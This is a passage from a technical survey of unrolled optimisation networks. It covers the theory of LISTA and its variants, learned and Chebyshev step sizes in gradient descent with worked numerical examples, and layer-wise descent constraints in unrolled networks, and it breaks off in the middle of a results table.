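The second result of Chen and colleagues shows that good weights exist, but not that training finds them. To test this, they drew a random Gaussian matrix A with 250 rows and 500 columns and trained LISTA networks with 16 layers. Each entry of x* was nonzero with probability 0.1, and the nonzero values were drawn from a standard Gaussian. In a network trained without noise, both the thresholds and the gap between W2 and I − W1 A fell towards zero with depth. They also trained LISTA-CP, which has the coupling built in and therefore a third as many matrix entries. It reached the same final accuracy as ordinary LISTA, and its intermediate layers were more accurate. Without noise, its error fell exponentially with depth.

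The gap in the late layers could be small partly because training hardly changed their weights. *A Design Space Study for LISTA and Beyond* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports starting LISTA from ISTA's weights, following the 2018 work, and those weights satisfy the coupling exactly. The falling thresholds are better evidence than this gap, since ISTA's thresholds are all equal and training had to change them.

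The training procedure also helps explain why the error fell steadily from layer to layer. Chen and colleagues added layers one at a time, training each new layer first and then all the layers so far. Every layer was therefore the output layer for a while, with the loss applied directly to it.

The theorem does not fully explain the result either. For any matrix of this shape, WᵀA has rank at most 250 but 500 ones on its diagonal, which forces μ to be at least about 0.045. The condition s < (1 + 1/μ)/2 then allows at most 11 nonzero entries, while the test vectors had about 50, so the trained networks converged well outside the range the proof covers. This is common for worst-case bounds of this kind, but it means the networks may not have learned the construction used in the proof.

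### Finding the Lasso solution

Ablin, Moreau and colleagues (2019), in *Learning step sizes for unfolded sparse coding*, ask what happens when the network's output converges to the Lasso solution instead. They assume the coupling from the start and write a layer as

x_{k+1} = S_{βλ}(x_k − αWᵀ(Ax_k − b)),

where each layer has its own W, α and β. With W = A and α = β, this is an ISTA step of size α. Their theorem has two conditions. The parameters must converge as depth grows, and the output must converge to the Lasso solution uniformly over all measurement vectors b, scaled so that the largest entry of Aᵀb is 1 in absolute value. Then in the limit

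(α/β)W = A,

so the last layers are ISTA steps with learned step sizes.

The proof again considers a late layer that leaves the target unchanged. If x is the Lasso solution and its entry i is positive, the optimality conditions say that a_iᵀ(b − Ax) = λ. The layer leaves this entry in place only if its correction cancels its threshold, which requires αw_iᵀ(b − Ax) = βλ. Combining the two equations gives

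(αw_i − βa_i)ᵀ(b − Ax) = 0.

Ablin and colleagues then vary b slightly around the column a_i. The Lasso solution doesn't change, but the residual b − Ax varies in every direction. Since αw_i − βa_i is orthogonal to all of these residuals, it must be zero, so αw_i = βa_i.

Ablin and colleagues illustrated the theorem by training a 40-layer LISTA with a 10 × 20 dictionary. αW and βA differed in the early layers, but the difference fell towards zero with depth, so the last layers had learned only a step size. The theorem does not constrain the early layers, because their inputs are still far from the solution and do not have to be left unchanged. Ablin and colleagues note that Moreau and Bruna had already observed deep LISTA layers staying close to ISTA.

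Requiring the network to work for every b is a strong condition. The two-column network in the previous section has a W1 that is not a multiple of Aᵀ, but it is not a counterexample because it fails on patches outside its training set. A network need not become ISTA if its training data cover only some inputs.

The theorem also applies when all layers share the same weights, as in Gregor and LeCun's original design. If repeating one coupled layer indefinitely converges to the Lasso solution for every b, that layer must be an ISTA step. A layer that runs only a fixed, small number of times need not be one. This is consistent with Gregor and LeCun's results for LCoD, where starting from the classical matrices helped only the networks with many steps.

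### Why the theorems agree

Both proofs require a late layer to leave its target unchanged, but the target is x* in one and the Lasso solution in the other. Without noise, the residual at x* is zero, so the layer's correction is zero for any W1. This leaves W1 unconstrained, but any positive threshold would move the estimate. At the Lasso solution, the residual is not zero, and the correction must balance the threshold in every nonzero entry. The threshold can therefore stay positive, but the weight matrix must be aligned with A.

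In the three-vector example, a layer with W = A, step 1 and threshold 0.1 leaves the Lasso solution (0.9, 0, 0) in place, because the correction raises the first entry to 1 and the threshold lowers it back to 0.9. But the same layer moves (1, 0, 0) to (0.9, 0, 0). No single layer can leave both points in place, so training has to favour one of them.

Papers often divide training losses into supervised losses, which measure the distance between the output and a given vector, and unsupervised losses, which measure the objective F at the output. Ablin and colleagues list 15 earlier unrolled networks for sparse problems, of which 13 used supervised losses. Whether a loss is supervised doesn't by itself determine which theorem is relevant. Gregor and LeCun's loss was supervised, but the given vectors were Lasso solutions, so it trains a network towards ISTA's answer, as the unsupervised loss does.

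Nagahisa, Hayakawa and Iiguni (2025), in *Loss Function Design for Deep Unfolded Sparse Signal Recovery*, tested the effect of the loss directly. They unrolled 120 iterations of ISTA and trained only the step sizes, once to minimise the distance to x* and once to minimise F, starting from 1/L each time. The matrices had 210 rows and 300 columns, about 30 entries of x* were nonzero, and the measurements were noisy.

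The unsupervised version reached nearly the same answer as ISTA in fewer iterations. The supervised version ended closer to x* than ISTA did but failed to minimise F. Both versions had the same architecture and initial weights, so the loss alone caused this difference. The loss also affected the step sizes. The supervised steps were large for the first 20 iterations and small afterwards, while the unsupervised steps zigzagged around 2.1/L for about 40 iterations.

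In this network the threshold is λ times the step size, so small late steps also mean small late thresholds, as in the theorem of Chen and colleagues. But small steps also weaken the correction. The Lasso solution is a fixed point of ISTA for any step size, so training only the step sizes cannot make x* the network's fixed point. The supervised version presumably does better by slowing down before it reaches the Lasso solution. If so, it is more like ISTA stopped early than like the network in the table above.

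Both versions still performed well when Nagahisa and colleagues changed the number of nonzero entries or the noise level. The result was different for iterative hard thresholding, a relative of ISTA with a nonconvex objective. This algorithm sets small entries to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Under the training conditions, the two losses gave similar accuracy. But with many more nonzero entries or much more noise, the supervised version did far worse than the untrained algorithm, while the unsupervised version still did better than the untrained one in most tests.

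### Where the speed comes from

A network trained to recover x* gains some of its speed from shrinking thresholds. With ISTA, a large λ gives fast convergence to a poor answer, and a small λ gives slow convergence to a better one. Starting with large thresholds and reducing them gives both speed and accuracy without learned matrices. Chen and colleagues compared LISTA-CP with a version of ISTA that halves λ whenever the iterates nearly stop changing. LISTA-CP converged much faster over 16 iterations, so shrinking thresholds explain only part of its speed.

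They reduced the error further with another classical technique, letting the largest entries in each layer skip the thresholding to avoid shrinking correct entries. The share that skipped grew by 1.2 percentage points per layer, up to 13%, and the improvement was noticeable from about the tenth layer on. The modified network also did well on photographs, where the sparse model is only approximate. With 20% as many measurements as pixels, it reconstructed test images at 28.25 dB, compared with 28.17 for LISTA, 27.18 for a conventional deep network and 25.37 for a classical solver (higher is better).

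#### Longer steps on sparse iterates

A network that still solves the Lasso can gain in a different way, by taking larger steps. ISTA's step size of 1/L is safe for every direction, including those that use all the columns of A at once. If the current estimate is nonzero only on a set S of positions, and the next one stays within S, then only the columns in S matter. The largest eigenvalue of AᵀA restricted to S, written L_S, is at most L and often much smaller. Ablin and colleagues use this in Oracle-ISTA, which tries a step of 1/L_S and falls back to 1/L if the result has a nonzero entry outside S. The objective never increases, and after finitely many steps the algorithm settles on the correct support and uses the longer step from then on.

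For large random Gaussian matrices, Ablin and colleagues give the limiting ratio

L_S/L → ((1 + √(ζγ))/(1 + √γ))²,

where γ is the number of columns divided by the number of rows and ζ is the fraction of columns in S. With twice as many columns as rows and 10% of them in use, the ratio is about 0.36, so the steps can be 2.8 times as long.

In the three-vector example, Oracle-ISTA does not improve on ISTA until step 14. After the first step every entry is nonzero, so L_S equals L and the two methods match exactly through step 13. Then only one column remains, so L_S drops from 3/2 to 1, and step 14 reaches (0.9, 0, 0) exactly, while ISTA only approaches it.

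Computing L_S at every step is expensive, so Ablin and colleagues proposed to learn the step sizes instead. Their network, Step-LISTA, keeps A and λ fixed and trains one number per layer to minimise F. Ablin and colleagues trained a 20-layer version and compared its steps with the values of L_S on the training data. The learned steps grew as the estimates became sparser, and most lay between 1/L_S and 2/L_S, a range in which a step still lowers F as long as the support stays within S. Here the trained numbers have a clear interpretation, because they follow a rule that the theory supplies without any training. (Learned step sizes also speed up gradient descent without thresholding, for a different reason.)

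Step-LISTA's advantage depends on sparsity. In tests with 64 × 256 dictionaries, it beat LISTA at λ = 0.8, where the solutions are very sparse. At λ = 0.1 the solutions had more nonzero entries, so Step-LISTA could not lengthen its steps much, and LISTA did better. Free matrices in the early layers can therefore help even when the target is the Lasso solution and the last layers have to return to ISTA.

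#### A matrix with low coherence

For recovering x*, the proof by Chen and colleagues already suggests which matrix to use, namely one with little leakage between entries. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ALISTA*, proposed to compute it in advance. Minimising the largest leak is costly, so they minimise the sum of the squares of all entries of WᵀA:

minimise ‖WᵀA‖_F² subject to w_iᵀa_i = 1 for every i.

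The layers of analytic LISTA, or ALISTA, are then

x_{k+1} = S_{θ_k}(x_k − γ_k Wᵀ(Ax_k − b)),

and training sets only the step size γ_k and the threshold θ_k. The table shows how much this saves for a 250 × 500 matrix and 16 layers.

| Network | What training sets | Trainable numbers |
|---|---|---|
| LISTA with separate layers | W1, W2 and a threshold in each layer | 6,000,016 |
| LISTA-CP | One matrix and a threshold in each layer | 2,000,016 |
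| TiLISTA | One matrix for all layers; a step size and a threshold in each | 125,032 |
| ALISTA | A step size and a threshold in each layer | 32 |
| Step-LISTA | A step size in each layer | 16 |

Liu and colleagues found that ALISTA performs about as well as the networks with learned matrices. On this task, then, learning millions of matrix entries added little beyond what a formula based on A alone could provide. The data were needed mainly to learn the 32 numbers that describe how large the entries of x* are and how quickly the error falls.

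The formula also shows that ALISTA works like a preconditioned gradient method. If the rows of A are linearly independent, a Lagrange multiplier gives the solution: w_i is (AAᵀ)⁻¹a_i, rescaled so that w_iᵀa_i = 1. Apart from the rescaling, Wᵀ is the pseudo-inverse of A. Multiplying the residual by the pseudo-inverse gives a gradient step on the squared error, preconditioned to even out progress across directions. In the three-vector example, AAᵀ is a multiple of the identity, so W = A, and ALISTA's steps differ from ordinary gradient steps of size 1 only in their shrinking thresholds.

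For most matrices A, W is not a multiple of A, so by the theorem of Ablin and colleagues, ALISTA cannot converge to the Lasso solution for every b. In their experiments, ALISTA did not converge when trained to minimise F. ALISTA therefore matches LISTA at recovering the true sparse code but fails at minimising F, even though both tasks are called sparse coding and both networks resemble ISTA.

Liu and colleagues also proved a limit on how fast trained networks can converge. If a coupled network produces no false entries and its matrices keep WᵀA away from the identity on small sets of columns, then with high probability its error shrinks no faster than linearly, meaning by a constant factor per layer. Better weights can improve that factor, but they cannot give such a network the quadratic convergence of Newton's method.

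#### When the dictionary prevents a speed-up

*Understanding the Learned Iterative Soft Thresholding Algorithm with matrix factorization* (Moreau and Bruna, 2017) gives an earlier explanation, for the Lasso, that depends more on the dictionary. The Lasso is easy when AᵀA is diagonal, because each entry of x can then be found separately. A suitable rotation of the coordinates makes any AᵀA diagonal, but the penalty ‖x‖₁ is a sum over the original coordinates and no longer splits into separate terms after a rotation. A useful rotation therefore has to make AᵀA nearly diagonal while changing ‖x‖₁ very little.

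*Understanding Trainable Sparse Coding via Matrix Factorization* (2016), a shorter version of this work, writes the idea as

AᵀA = UᵀDU − R,

where U is the rotation, D is diagonal, and the remainder R is positive semidefinite and should be small. If such a factorisation exists, an algorithm that uses it has a better convergence bound than ISTA. A network called FacNet implements this algorithm with trainable parameters. LISTA includes FacNet as a special case, so the best LISTA weights do at least as well.

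Moreau and Bruna tested the explanation by constructing dictionaries on which LISTA should fail if the explanation is correct. For these dictionaries, the rotation that diagonalises AᵀA mixes all the coordinates and so changes the penalty a great deal. LISTA did not beat ISTA on them. This is useful evidence, because a theory that covered only successes would be easy to fit to almost any trained network. The result also shows that a fixed training distribution is not enough for a speed-up. Chen and colleagues object that the analysis is indirect and gives only sublinear convergence. This rate differs from the linear rate partly because Moreau and Bruna trained LISTA to minimise the Lasso objective, while the linear rate applies to recovering x*.

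All of these results are for networks that keep ISTA's connections between iterations. Meng and colleagues searched for better connections in a 16-layer LISTA, where each layer could receive a learned average of earlier outputs and use one of three nonlinear functions. They trained over 25,000 designs in each search, then built a network from the connections that most of the best 50 shared. This network had 42 connections that LISTA lacks and consistently recovered x* more accurately, including in related settings where they retrained it without a new search. It also beat a network with 14 added connections modelled on FISTA's momentum, and one with all 105 possible connections. ISTA's structure is thus a good starting point for this task, but training a network with that structure does not produce the best network of that depth.

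## Learned step sizes in unrolled gradient descent

Training has the least room to change an algorithm when it sets a single number per layer. Without the penalty and the thresholding, ISTA becomes gradient descent on the squared error,

x_{k+1} = x_k − γ_k Aᵀ(Ax_k − b),

with one trainable step size γ_k in each layer. Every layer is a gradient step whatever values training chooses, so there might seem to be nothing left to interpret. But the learned steps turned out to be hard to explain.

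In *Convergence Acceleration via Chebyshev Step*, Takabe and Wadayama (2020) trained a 25-layer network of this kind on noiseless problems with 300 unknowns and 600 measurements, so x* was the only minimiser. They started every step size at 0.3 and trained the network to bring its output close to x*. After 20 to 25 layers, its error was falling much more steeply than that of gradient descent with the best constant step.

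The learned steps zigzagged from layer to layer, as did some of those that Nagahisa and colleagues later learned for ISTA. The standard recommendation is a constant step of 2/(L + ℓ), where L and ℓ are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of AᵀA. Any step above 2/L increases the error in some direction. Longer steps can be safe in ISTA when the iterates are sparse, but these problems have no sparsity.

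### Several steps as one polynomial

Let e_k = x_k − x* be the error of the k-th iterate. Without noise b = Ax*, so the gradient is AᵀAe_k, and each layer multiplies the error by the matrix I − γ_kAᵀA. Along an eigenvector of AᵀA with eigenvalue λ, the layer simply multiplies the error by 1 − γ_kλ. The eigenvalue is also the curvature of the squared error in that direction, so steep directions have large eigenvalues. Together, T layers multiply the error in that direction by

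p(λ) = (1 − γ_0λ)(1 − γ_1λ)…(1 − γ_{T−1}λ).

This polynomial equals 1 at λ = 0, and its roots are the reciprocals of the step sizes. Choosing T step sizes therefore means choosing T roots. A root at an eigenvalue removes all the error along its eigenvectors, so with as many steps as eigenvalues, gradient descent could reach x* exactly. A network with far fewer layers needs roots that make |p(λ)| small at all the eigenvalues.

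The largest |p(λ)| over the eigenvalues is the spectral radius of the T-layer map, the factor by which the layers shrink the error in the worst case. Minimising it directly is nonconvex in general when T is 2 or more. Takabe and Wadayama instead minimise an upper bound, the largest |p(λ)| anywhere between ℓ and L. A Chebyshev polynomial, shifted and scaled to fit this interval, minimises the bound. On the interval, it oscillates between R and −R, reaching these values T + 1 times in total.

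No other choice of steps does better. Suppose another polynomial q, also equal to 1 at zero, stayed strictly between −R and R on the interval. Then p − q would have alternating signs at the T + 1 extremes of p, so it would have T zeros between them, plus another at λ = 0. A nonzero polynomial of degree at most T cannot have T + 1 zeros, so q cannot exist.

The reciprocals of the roots are the Chebyshev steps,

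γ_t = 1 / [(L + ℓ)/2 + ((L − ℓ)/2)·cos((2t + 1)π/(2T))], for t = 0, …, T − 1.

If κ = L/ℓ is the condition number of AᵀA and r = (√κ + 1)/(√κ − 1), then T iterations with Chebyshev step sizes reduce the worst-case error to R = 2/(r^T + r^(−T)) times its initial value, while the best constant step size reduces it to ((κ − 1)/(κ + 1))^T times that value. For large κ, the number of iterations needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to κ with a constant step size, but only to √κ with Chebyshev step sizes. Momentum methods also achieve √κ scaling, and no method that uses only gradients can improve on it in general.

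### Two steps for eigenvalues between 1 and 10

If the eigenvalues lie between 1 and 10 and T = 2, the roots are 5.5 ± 4.5·cos(π/4), or 8.68 and 2.32, and the step sizes are their reciprocals, 0.115 and 0.431. These two steps reduce the worst-case error to 0.503 of its initial size, whereas two steps of the best constant size, 2/11, reduce it to 0.669.

The long step is more than twice the safe limit of 2/L = 0.2. On its own, it multiplies the error in the steepest direction by about −3.3. But the short step multiplies that error by −0.15, so the two steps together leave 0.503 of it. In the flattest direction, the short step removes 12% of the error, and the long step then removes 43% of what remains.

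The long step can also raise the objective. If the initial error is 1 in both the flattest and the steepest directions, ½‖Ax − b‖² falls from 5.5 to 0.51 after the short step, then rises to 1.39 after the long one. The distance to x* still falls with each step, from 1.41 to 0.90 to 0.71.

The gain is larger with longer schedules. After ten steps, the worst-case factor is 0.134 with the constant step, 0.032 with the Chebyshev pair repeated five times, and 0.003 with ten Chebyshev steps chosen together.

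### How closely the learned steps match

To compare the formula with trained networks, Takabe and Wadayama used random matrices with 1,200 rows and 300 columns, for which the eigenvalues of AᵀA lie roughly between 1 and 9. For six layers, the Chebyshev steps run from 0.113 to 0.880, while the best constant step is 0.2. They trained networks with 6 and 15 layers, each depth on five different matrices, and sorted the learned steps by size. The sorted steps varied little among the five networks of each depth and were close to the Chebyshev steps, especially for the smaller steps.

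The learned steps matched the Chebyshev steps less closely at larger step sizes, and less closely with six layers than with 15. The pair's earlier paper, *Theoretical Interpretation of Learned Step Size in Deep-Unfolded Gradient Descent* (2020), says only that Chebyshev steps "qualitatively reproduce" the learned ones. In a six-layer example, the spectral radius was 0.262 with constant steps, 0.074 with learned steps and 0.029 with Chebyshev steps. Training thus achieved much of the available improvement, but the worst-case factor for the learned steps was still about two and a half times that for the Chebyshev steps.

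Takabe and Wadayama attribute the difference to the loss, which sums the squared error over all directions, whereas Chebyshev steps minimise the largest factor. The learned steps gave smaller factors where many eigenvalues lay close together and larger ones elsewhere. The two-step example shows the same effect. If the eigenvalues are spread evenly between 1 and 10 and the initial error is equally likely to point in any direction, one can compute the pair of steps with the lowest average squared error.

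| Pair of steps | Factor at λ = 1 | Factor at λ = 5.5 | Factor at λ = 10 | Worst case | Average of squared factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: 0.182, 0.182 | 0.669 | 0 | 0.669 | 0.669 | 0.090 |
| Chebyshev: 0.115, 0.431 | 0.503 | −0.503 | 0.503 | 0.503 | 0.118 |
| Best on average: 0.118, 0.266 | 0.648 | −0.162 | 0.293 | 0.648 | 0.048 |

The short step is almost the same as in the Chebyshev pair, but the long one is much shorter. Takabe and Wadayama saw a similar pattern in their networks. The Chebyshev pair has a higher average error than the constant step, so there is no reason to expect training on this loss to reproduce the pair exactly.

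Their earlier paper also proves that the training loss gives an upper bound on the spectral radius. The loss averages the squared factors over n directions, so the largest factor is at most √n times the root of that average, where √n is about 17 for 300 unknowns. Lowering the loss therefore lowers the bound on the spectral radius, but the bound is too loose to imply that training finds the Chebyshev steps.

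The difference matters when the network runs beyond its trained depth. At 15 layers, the learned steps gave a slightly smaller error than the Chebyshev steps. When Takabe and Wadayama repeated both schedules, the Chebyshev steps gave the smaller error, because the direction with the largest factor dominates the error over many repetitions. *Learning Algorithm Hyperparameters for Fast Parametric Convex Optimization* (2024) instead trains varying steps for the first iterations and a constant step for all later ones, which guarantees convergence however long the solver runs.

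### The order of the steps

The formula gives the step sizes but not their order. On a quadratic objective, the order doesn't affect the output because the factors 1 − γ_kλ can be multiplied in any order. The zigzag therefore needs a separate explanation, and Takabe and Wadayama found one in the training procedure.

Like Chen and colleagues, Takabe and Wadayama added layers one at a time. With two layers, swapping the step sizes leaves the loss unchanged, so there are two equally good solutions. The starting value of the new step size determined which one training reached. They then imitated this layer-by-layer procedure to order the Chebyshev steps. For 11 layers and several starting values, the result matched the learned schedule, including its zigzag.

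The zigzag, the most striking feature of the learned schedule, thus had no effect on the network's final output. It was an artifact of how the network was built rather than part of the algorithm, and the speed came from the sizes of the steps.

### Why a single layer can be the wrong unit

Each layer of this network is a gradient step, but the network's speed comes from the combined effect of the steps. One step is 0.880, well above the problem's safe limit of 0.22, and its benefit becomes clear only when all six factors are multiplied together. Takabe and Wadayama saw a similar effect when they fitted a regression with 98 variables to crime statistics by repeating a cycle of 32 Chebyshev steps. The error rose and fell along the way, but the estimates at the end of each cycle were reasonably accurate and converged quickly.

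The output of a block of layers does not determine what happens inside it, either. For eigenvalues between 1 and 10, take a first step of 2/11 from x_0 to x_1, and then compute

x_2 = 1.503·(x_1 − (2/11)·Aᵀ(Ax_1 − b)) − 0.503·x_0,

where the exact weights are 242/161 and 81/161. This is the Chebyshev semi-iterative method, which uses momentum. Its two steps multiply the error by the same polynomial as the two Chebyshev steps, so x_2 is identical for every b and every starting point. The intermediate vectors differ. In the steepest direction, the first step leaves −0.82 of the error with the momentum method and −0.15 with the short Chebyshev step.

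Every layer of the learned network is a gradient step, but comparing each layer with one step of constant-step gradient descent would show a mismatch. To see that the network is closely related to a known method, one has to compare the whole block of layers with the polynomial.

### Chebyshev steps before unrolling

The step sizes that looked uninterpretable in a trained network had been in the literature since 1953. Altschuler and Parrilo (2026), in *Stepsize Hedging*, credit David Young with showing that the best step sizes for quadratic problems come from the roots of Chebyshev polynomials. Takabe and Wadayama derived these step sizes by extending a method for average consensus, in which connected devices agree on the average of their values.

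Young's argument works only for quadratic objectives, whose curvature is the same everywhere. On other convex functions, the curvature can change between the short step and the long one. For example, a function of one variable might have its minimum at 0, curvature 10 within a distance of 1 from the minimum, and curvature 1 beyond that. Starting at 2.30, the short Chebyshev step from the earlier example lands at 1, and the long step jumps to −3.31. Repeating the pair from there does not converge to the minimum, because the iterate keeps switching sides and its distance from the minimum after each pair settles at about 2.98. The constant step 2/11 does converge.

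For decades, nobody knew whether varying the step size could provably beat constant steps for general convex functions. Altschuler showed in a 2018 thesis that it could, for functions whose curvature stays between two positive bounds. For bounds of 1 and 10, Altschuler's formula gives a step of 0.138 followed by one of 0.265. The second exceeds the safe limit of 0.2, but by much less than the long Chebyshev step. The worst-case factor falls only slightly, from 0.669 to 0.633, because the pair has to work for functions like the one above as well as for quadratics.

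### Long steps on smooth convex functions

In *Provably Faster Gradient Descent via Long Steps*, Grimmer (2023) studied repeating patterns of step sizes for convex functions whose curvature is at most L and has no positive lower bound. In units of 1/L, one pattern alternates between 2.9 and 1.5. Another has 127 steps, most between 1.4 and 4, with one step of 370 in the middle. The objective can rise within a pattern, so Grimmer used a computer to prove that it falls enough over the whole pattern.

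After T steps of the longest pattern, the gap to the minimum is at most about LD²/(5.83T), where D bounds the distance from the minimiser. This bound alone doesn't show that the pattern beats the best constant step. The textbook bound for constant steps is about LD²/(2T), but Grimmer notes that sharper analyses improve it to LD²/(4T + 2), and by roughly another factor of two with somewhat longer constant steps.

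Later results made the comparison clear by improving the power of T. Grimmer, Shu and Wang (2023), in *Accelerated Gradient Descent via Long Steps*, proved an error proportional to 1/T^1.0564. At the same time, Altschuler and Parrilo (2023), in *Acceleration by Stepsize Hedging I*, introduced the silver schedule, which improves the power to about 1.27. The version for smooth convex functions starts with a step of √2, again in units of 1/L. To extend a schedule, one writes it twice and puts a longer step between the copies. Seven steps are therefore

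1.41, 2, 1.41, 3.41, 1.41, 2, 1.41,

and the next long step is 6.83. Unlike with quadratics, the order now matters. Altschuler and Parrilo report that reversing their two-step schedule for functions with bounded positive curvature can make the error grow.

Altschuler and Parrilo call the underlying idea hedging. Short steps do badly on functions with a long, gentle slope, while long steps do badly on steep bowls. No single convex function can be the worst case for both, so a mixture of short and long steps can beat any constant step. To show this benefit, they bound the progress of many steps together, because they consider analyses that bound each step separately "too shortsighted" to prove any acceleration.

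Ye and Liu (2026), in *Silver Rate Is (Almost) Optimal for Gradient Descent*, proved that no schedule of nonnegative steps fixed in advance can achieve a better power of T than the silver schedule. Jeong and Hong (2026), in *Silver rate is sharp for gradient descent*, closed the remaining gap to within a constant factor and also covered schedules with negative steps. Momentum achieves an error proportional to 1/T² on the same functions. So step sizes alone can match momentum on quadratics but not on smooth convex functions in general.

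### Learned schedules beyond quadratics

Near its minimum, a smooth function with positive curvature is almost quadratic, so Chebyshev steps can still help there. Takabe and Wadayama extended these steps to other iterations, including a slightly smoothed version of ISTA. Their method computes the ordinary update, then multiplies the change by a factor from the Chebyshev formula, repeating a cycle of eight factors. On sparse recovery with 512 unknowns and 256 measurements, the method took 250 to 300 iterations to reach the error that ISTA reached after 3,000. It needed no training, but the formula requires estimates of the extreme eigenvalues. The convergence guarantee covers only iterates already close to the solution.

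Other learned schedules still lack such an explanation. In *Slack-Free Deep-Unfolded Combinatorial Optimization Solver for Inequality Constraints*, Hagiwara, Arai and Takabe (2026) unrolled a solver for the knapsack problem, where the goal is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. At each iteration, the solver samples many sets of items at random, favouring valuable ones. It then compares their average weight with the limit and adjusts a single number that controls how strongly weight counts against an item. Training sets the size of this adjustment at each iteration.

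On 500 random problems with 200 items each, the trained solver found the best set every time within 15 iterations. The solver with the best fixed step from a small search needed about 30 iterations to solve almost all of them. The learned steps again varied strongly between iterations. Hagiwara and colleagues also trained this solver one iteration at a time, so part of the variation may come from the training procedure, as it did in gradient descent. But the updates are not linear, so the order of the steps may also affect the result. Hagiwara and colleagues leave why the learned schedule is faster to future work.

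## Unrolled networks whose layers do not descend

When training sets only the step sizes, every layer remains a gradient step. When it sets the whole update, the vectors between layers need not approach the answer until the very end. Hadou, NaderiAlizadeh and Ribeiro demonstrate this in *Robust Stochastically-Descending Unrolled Networks* by unrolling gradient descent on least squares. Each layer computes

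x_l = x_{l−1} − N_l(x_{l−1}, b),

where a small neural network N_l, with its own weights in each layer, replaces the gradient step. The training loss is the squared distance between the last layer's output and the minimiser.

On a test problem, ordinary gradient descent moved steadily towards the minimum. The network's estimates wandered, at times in opposite directions, and then jumped close to the minimum in the last one or two layers. When Hadou and colleagues added noise to the estimate at the third step, gradient descent recovered because its later steps still pointed downhill from the new position. The network's final estimate was further from the minimum than its starting point.

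This design keeps little of gradient descent beyond subtracting something from the current estimate, so the example shows what is possible with unrolling but may not be typical. Hadou and colleagues also acknowledge that noise between layers is artificial and unlikely in practice. Adding it is still a useful test, because a network that imitates gradient descent should recover from it.

### Why the loss permits wandering

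Every layer receives b, so the last layer could compute the answer by itself. If x̂(b) is the minimiser and the last small network learns N(x, b) = x − x̂(b), the final output is x̂(b) whatever the earlier layers output. The loss then gives those layers no training signal, because changing their outputs does not change the final output.

But a network of this kind would also pass the noise test, and the trained one failed it. Its later layers must have relied on the estimates from the earlier layers, even though those estimates were not good.

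A problem with one unknown shows how this can happen. Let A = 1, so the answer is b. The three networks below each have two layers, start from zero, and have zero loss for every b. The last two columns use b = 1, and the noise adds 0.5 between the layers.

| First layer | Second layer | Distance from the answer after each layer | Final distance with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient step of size 1 | Gradient step of size ½ | 0, then 0 | 0.25 |
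| Returns −3b | Adds 4b | 4, then 0 | 0.5 |
| Returns b/10 | Multiplies by 10 | 0.9, then 0 | 5 |

The second network moves away from the answer before reaching it. The third gets closer at every layer, but it is by far the most sensitive to noise, ending five times as far from the answer as it started when noise is added. Descending along the usual path is therefore not enough for robustness, and a layer must also descend from points near that path.

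### Requiring each layer to descend

Hadou and colleagues keep the loss on the final output and add a constraint for every layer. In one version, the distance to the solution must shrink on average:

average of ‖x_l − x̂‖ ≤ (1 − ε) × average of ‖x_{l−1} − x̂‖.

The other version uses the norm of the objective's gradient instead of the distance. Training also adds random noise to each layer's input, with less noise in later layers. Adding noise would rule out the third network in the table, because its second layer turns a distance of 0.9 into one of about 5 when the noise is 0.5.

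To enforce the constraints, training adds a penalty to the loss for each layer, equal to a weight times the amount by which the layer violates its constraint. Training alternates between updating the network to lower the total loss and updating the penalty weights, raising them for layers that violate their constraints and lowering them for the others, though never below zero. In optimisation theory, these weights are called dual variables.

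Their experiments set ε to 0.05, which is a mild requirement. Ten layers that barely meet it still leave 60% of the initial distance, so most of the progress has to come from minimizing the loss on the final output.

The choice of measure matters more. Both Chebyshev steps in the previous section's example reduce the distance to x*, but the gradient norm falls from 10.05 to 1.76 and then rises to 5.06. On problems like this, requiring the gradient norm to fall at every layer would exclude the two-step schedule that is best in the worst case. Requiring the distance to fall could exclude it too once training adds noise, because the long step multiplies noise in the steepest direction by −3.3. Requiring descent at every layer can thus rule out methods whose benefit appears only over several layers.

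Hadou and colleagues prove that, under assumptions about the network's flexibility and the amount of data, each layer satisfies its constraint up to a margin ζ with probability 1 − δ. As depth grows, the smallest gradient norm reached so far is then on average at most

(1/ε)(ζ + δM/(1 − δ)),

where M is an upper bound on the gradient norm. With ε = 0.05, the factor in front is 20. The limit describes ever deeper networks trained with these constraints. It gives no guarantee about running a ten-layer network for longer, since each layer has its own weights and there is no eleventh layer to run.

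### LISTA and missing pixels

LISTA is a fairer test than the first example because its layers keep the form of ISTA. Hadou and colleagues trained ten layers, each with its own matrices, on 32,000 greyscale photographs of 1,024 pixels. They used a random matrix with 1,228 columns as the dictionary and computed the Lasso solution for each image with 10,000 iterations of ISTA.

With or without the constraints, the final layer's output came very close to the Lasso solution on test images. In standard LISTA, nearly all of the decrease in the objective and in the distance to the solution happened in the first and last layers. Part of the first layer's progress may have come from removing the random starting vector. With the constraints, both measures fell gradually across the layers.

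In another run, Hadou and colleagues left only the first layer unconstrained. That layer moved away from the solution and raised the objective, and the remaining layers then descended. The researchers conclude that the direction an unconstrained layer takes is largely arbitrary.

The constraints also helped on unfamiliar inputs. When Hadou and colleagues added noise to the test images and recomputed the Lasso solutions, standard LISTA had larger errors than the constrained version at every noise level, and the gap widened as the noise grew. Training standard LISTA with noise between layers made it more robust to noise there but helped little on noisy images, so most of the constrained version's advantage on those images came from the constraints.

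In the second application, Hadou and colleagues hid the central 24 × 24 pixels of 64 × 64 face images and trained a five-layer network to restore them. Each layer first takes a gradient step towards agreement with the visible pixels. It then uses a trained, reversible network to convert the image into a vector that should be short if the image is realistic, shrinks this vector, and converts it back into an image.

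Here the unconstrained network's estimates did approach the original faces steadily, layer by layer, on 976 test images, almost exactly as the constrained network's did. But the length of the converted vector fluctuated, and only the constrained network lowered the full objective at every layer. Whether the unconstrained network descends thus depends on the measure used. The constrained network again handled noisy inputs better, so the difference had practical consequences even though the two networks' intermediate images looked alike.

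### Problems with constraints of their own

*Unrolled Neural Networks for Constrained Optimization* (Hadou and Ribeiro, 2026) extends the method to problems whose solution must satisfy inequalities. The source algorithm, dual ascent, gives each inequality a weight that penalises violating it. It finds the x that minimises the objective plus the weighted violations, then increases the weight of every inequality that x violates and decreases the others.

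A four-layer network learns the minimisation, and a 16-layer network learns the price updates, calling the first network at every layer. In the main experiment, the training constraints require the gradient norm to halve at each layer of the first network and the violations to halve at each layer of the second. Hadou and Ribeiro tested this on 100 quadratic problems with 1,000 unknowns and 812 linear inequalities, and the table gives averages over these problems. They stopped OSQP, a classical solver, after the same running time.

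| Method | Gap to the best objective | Mean violation | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|---|
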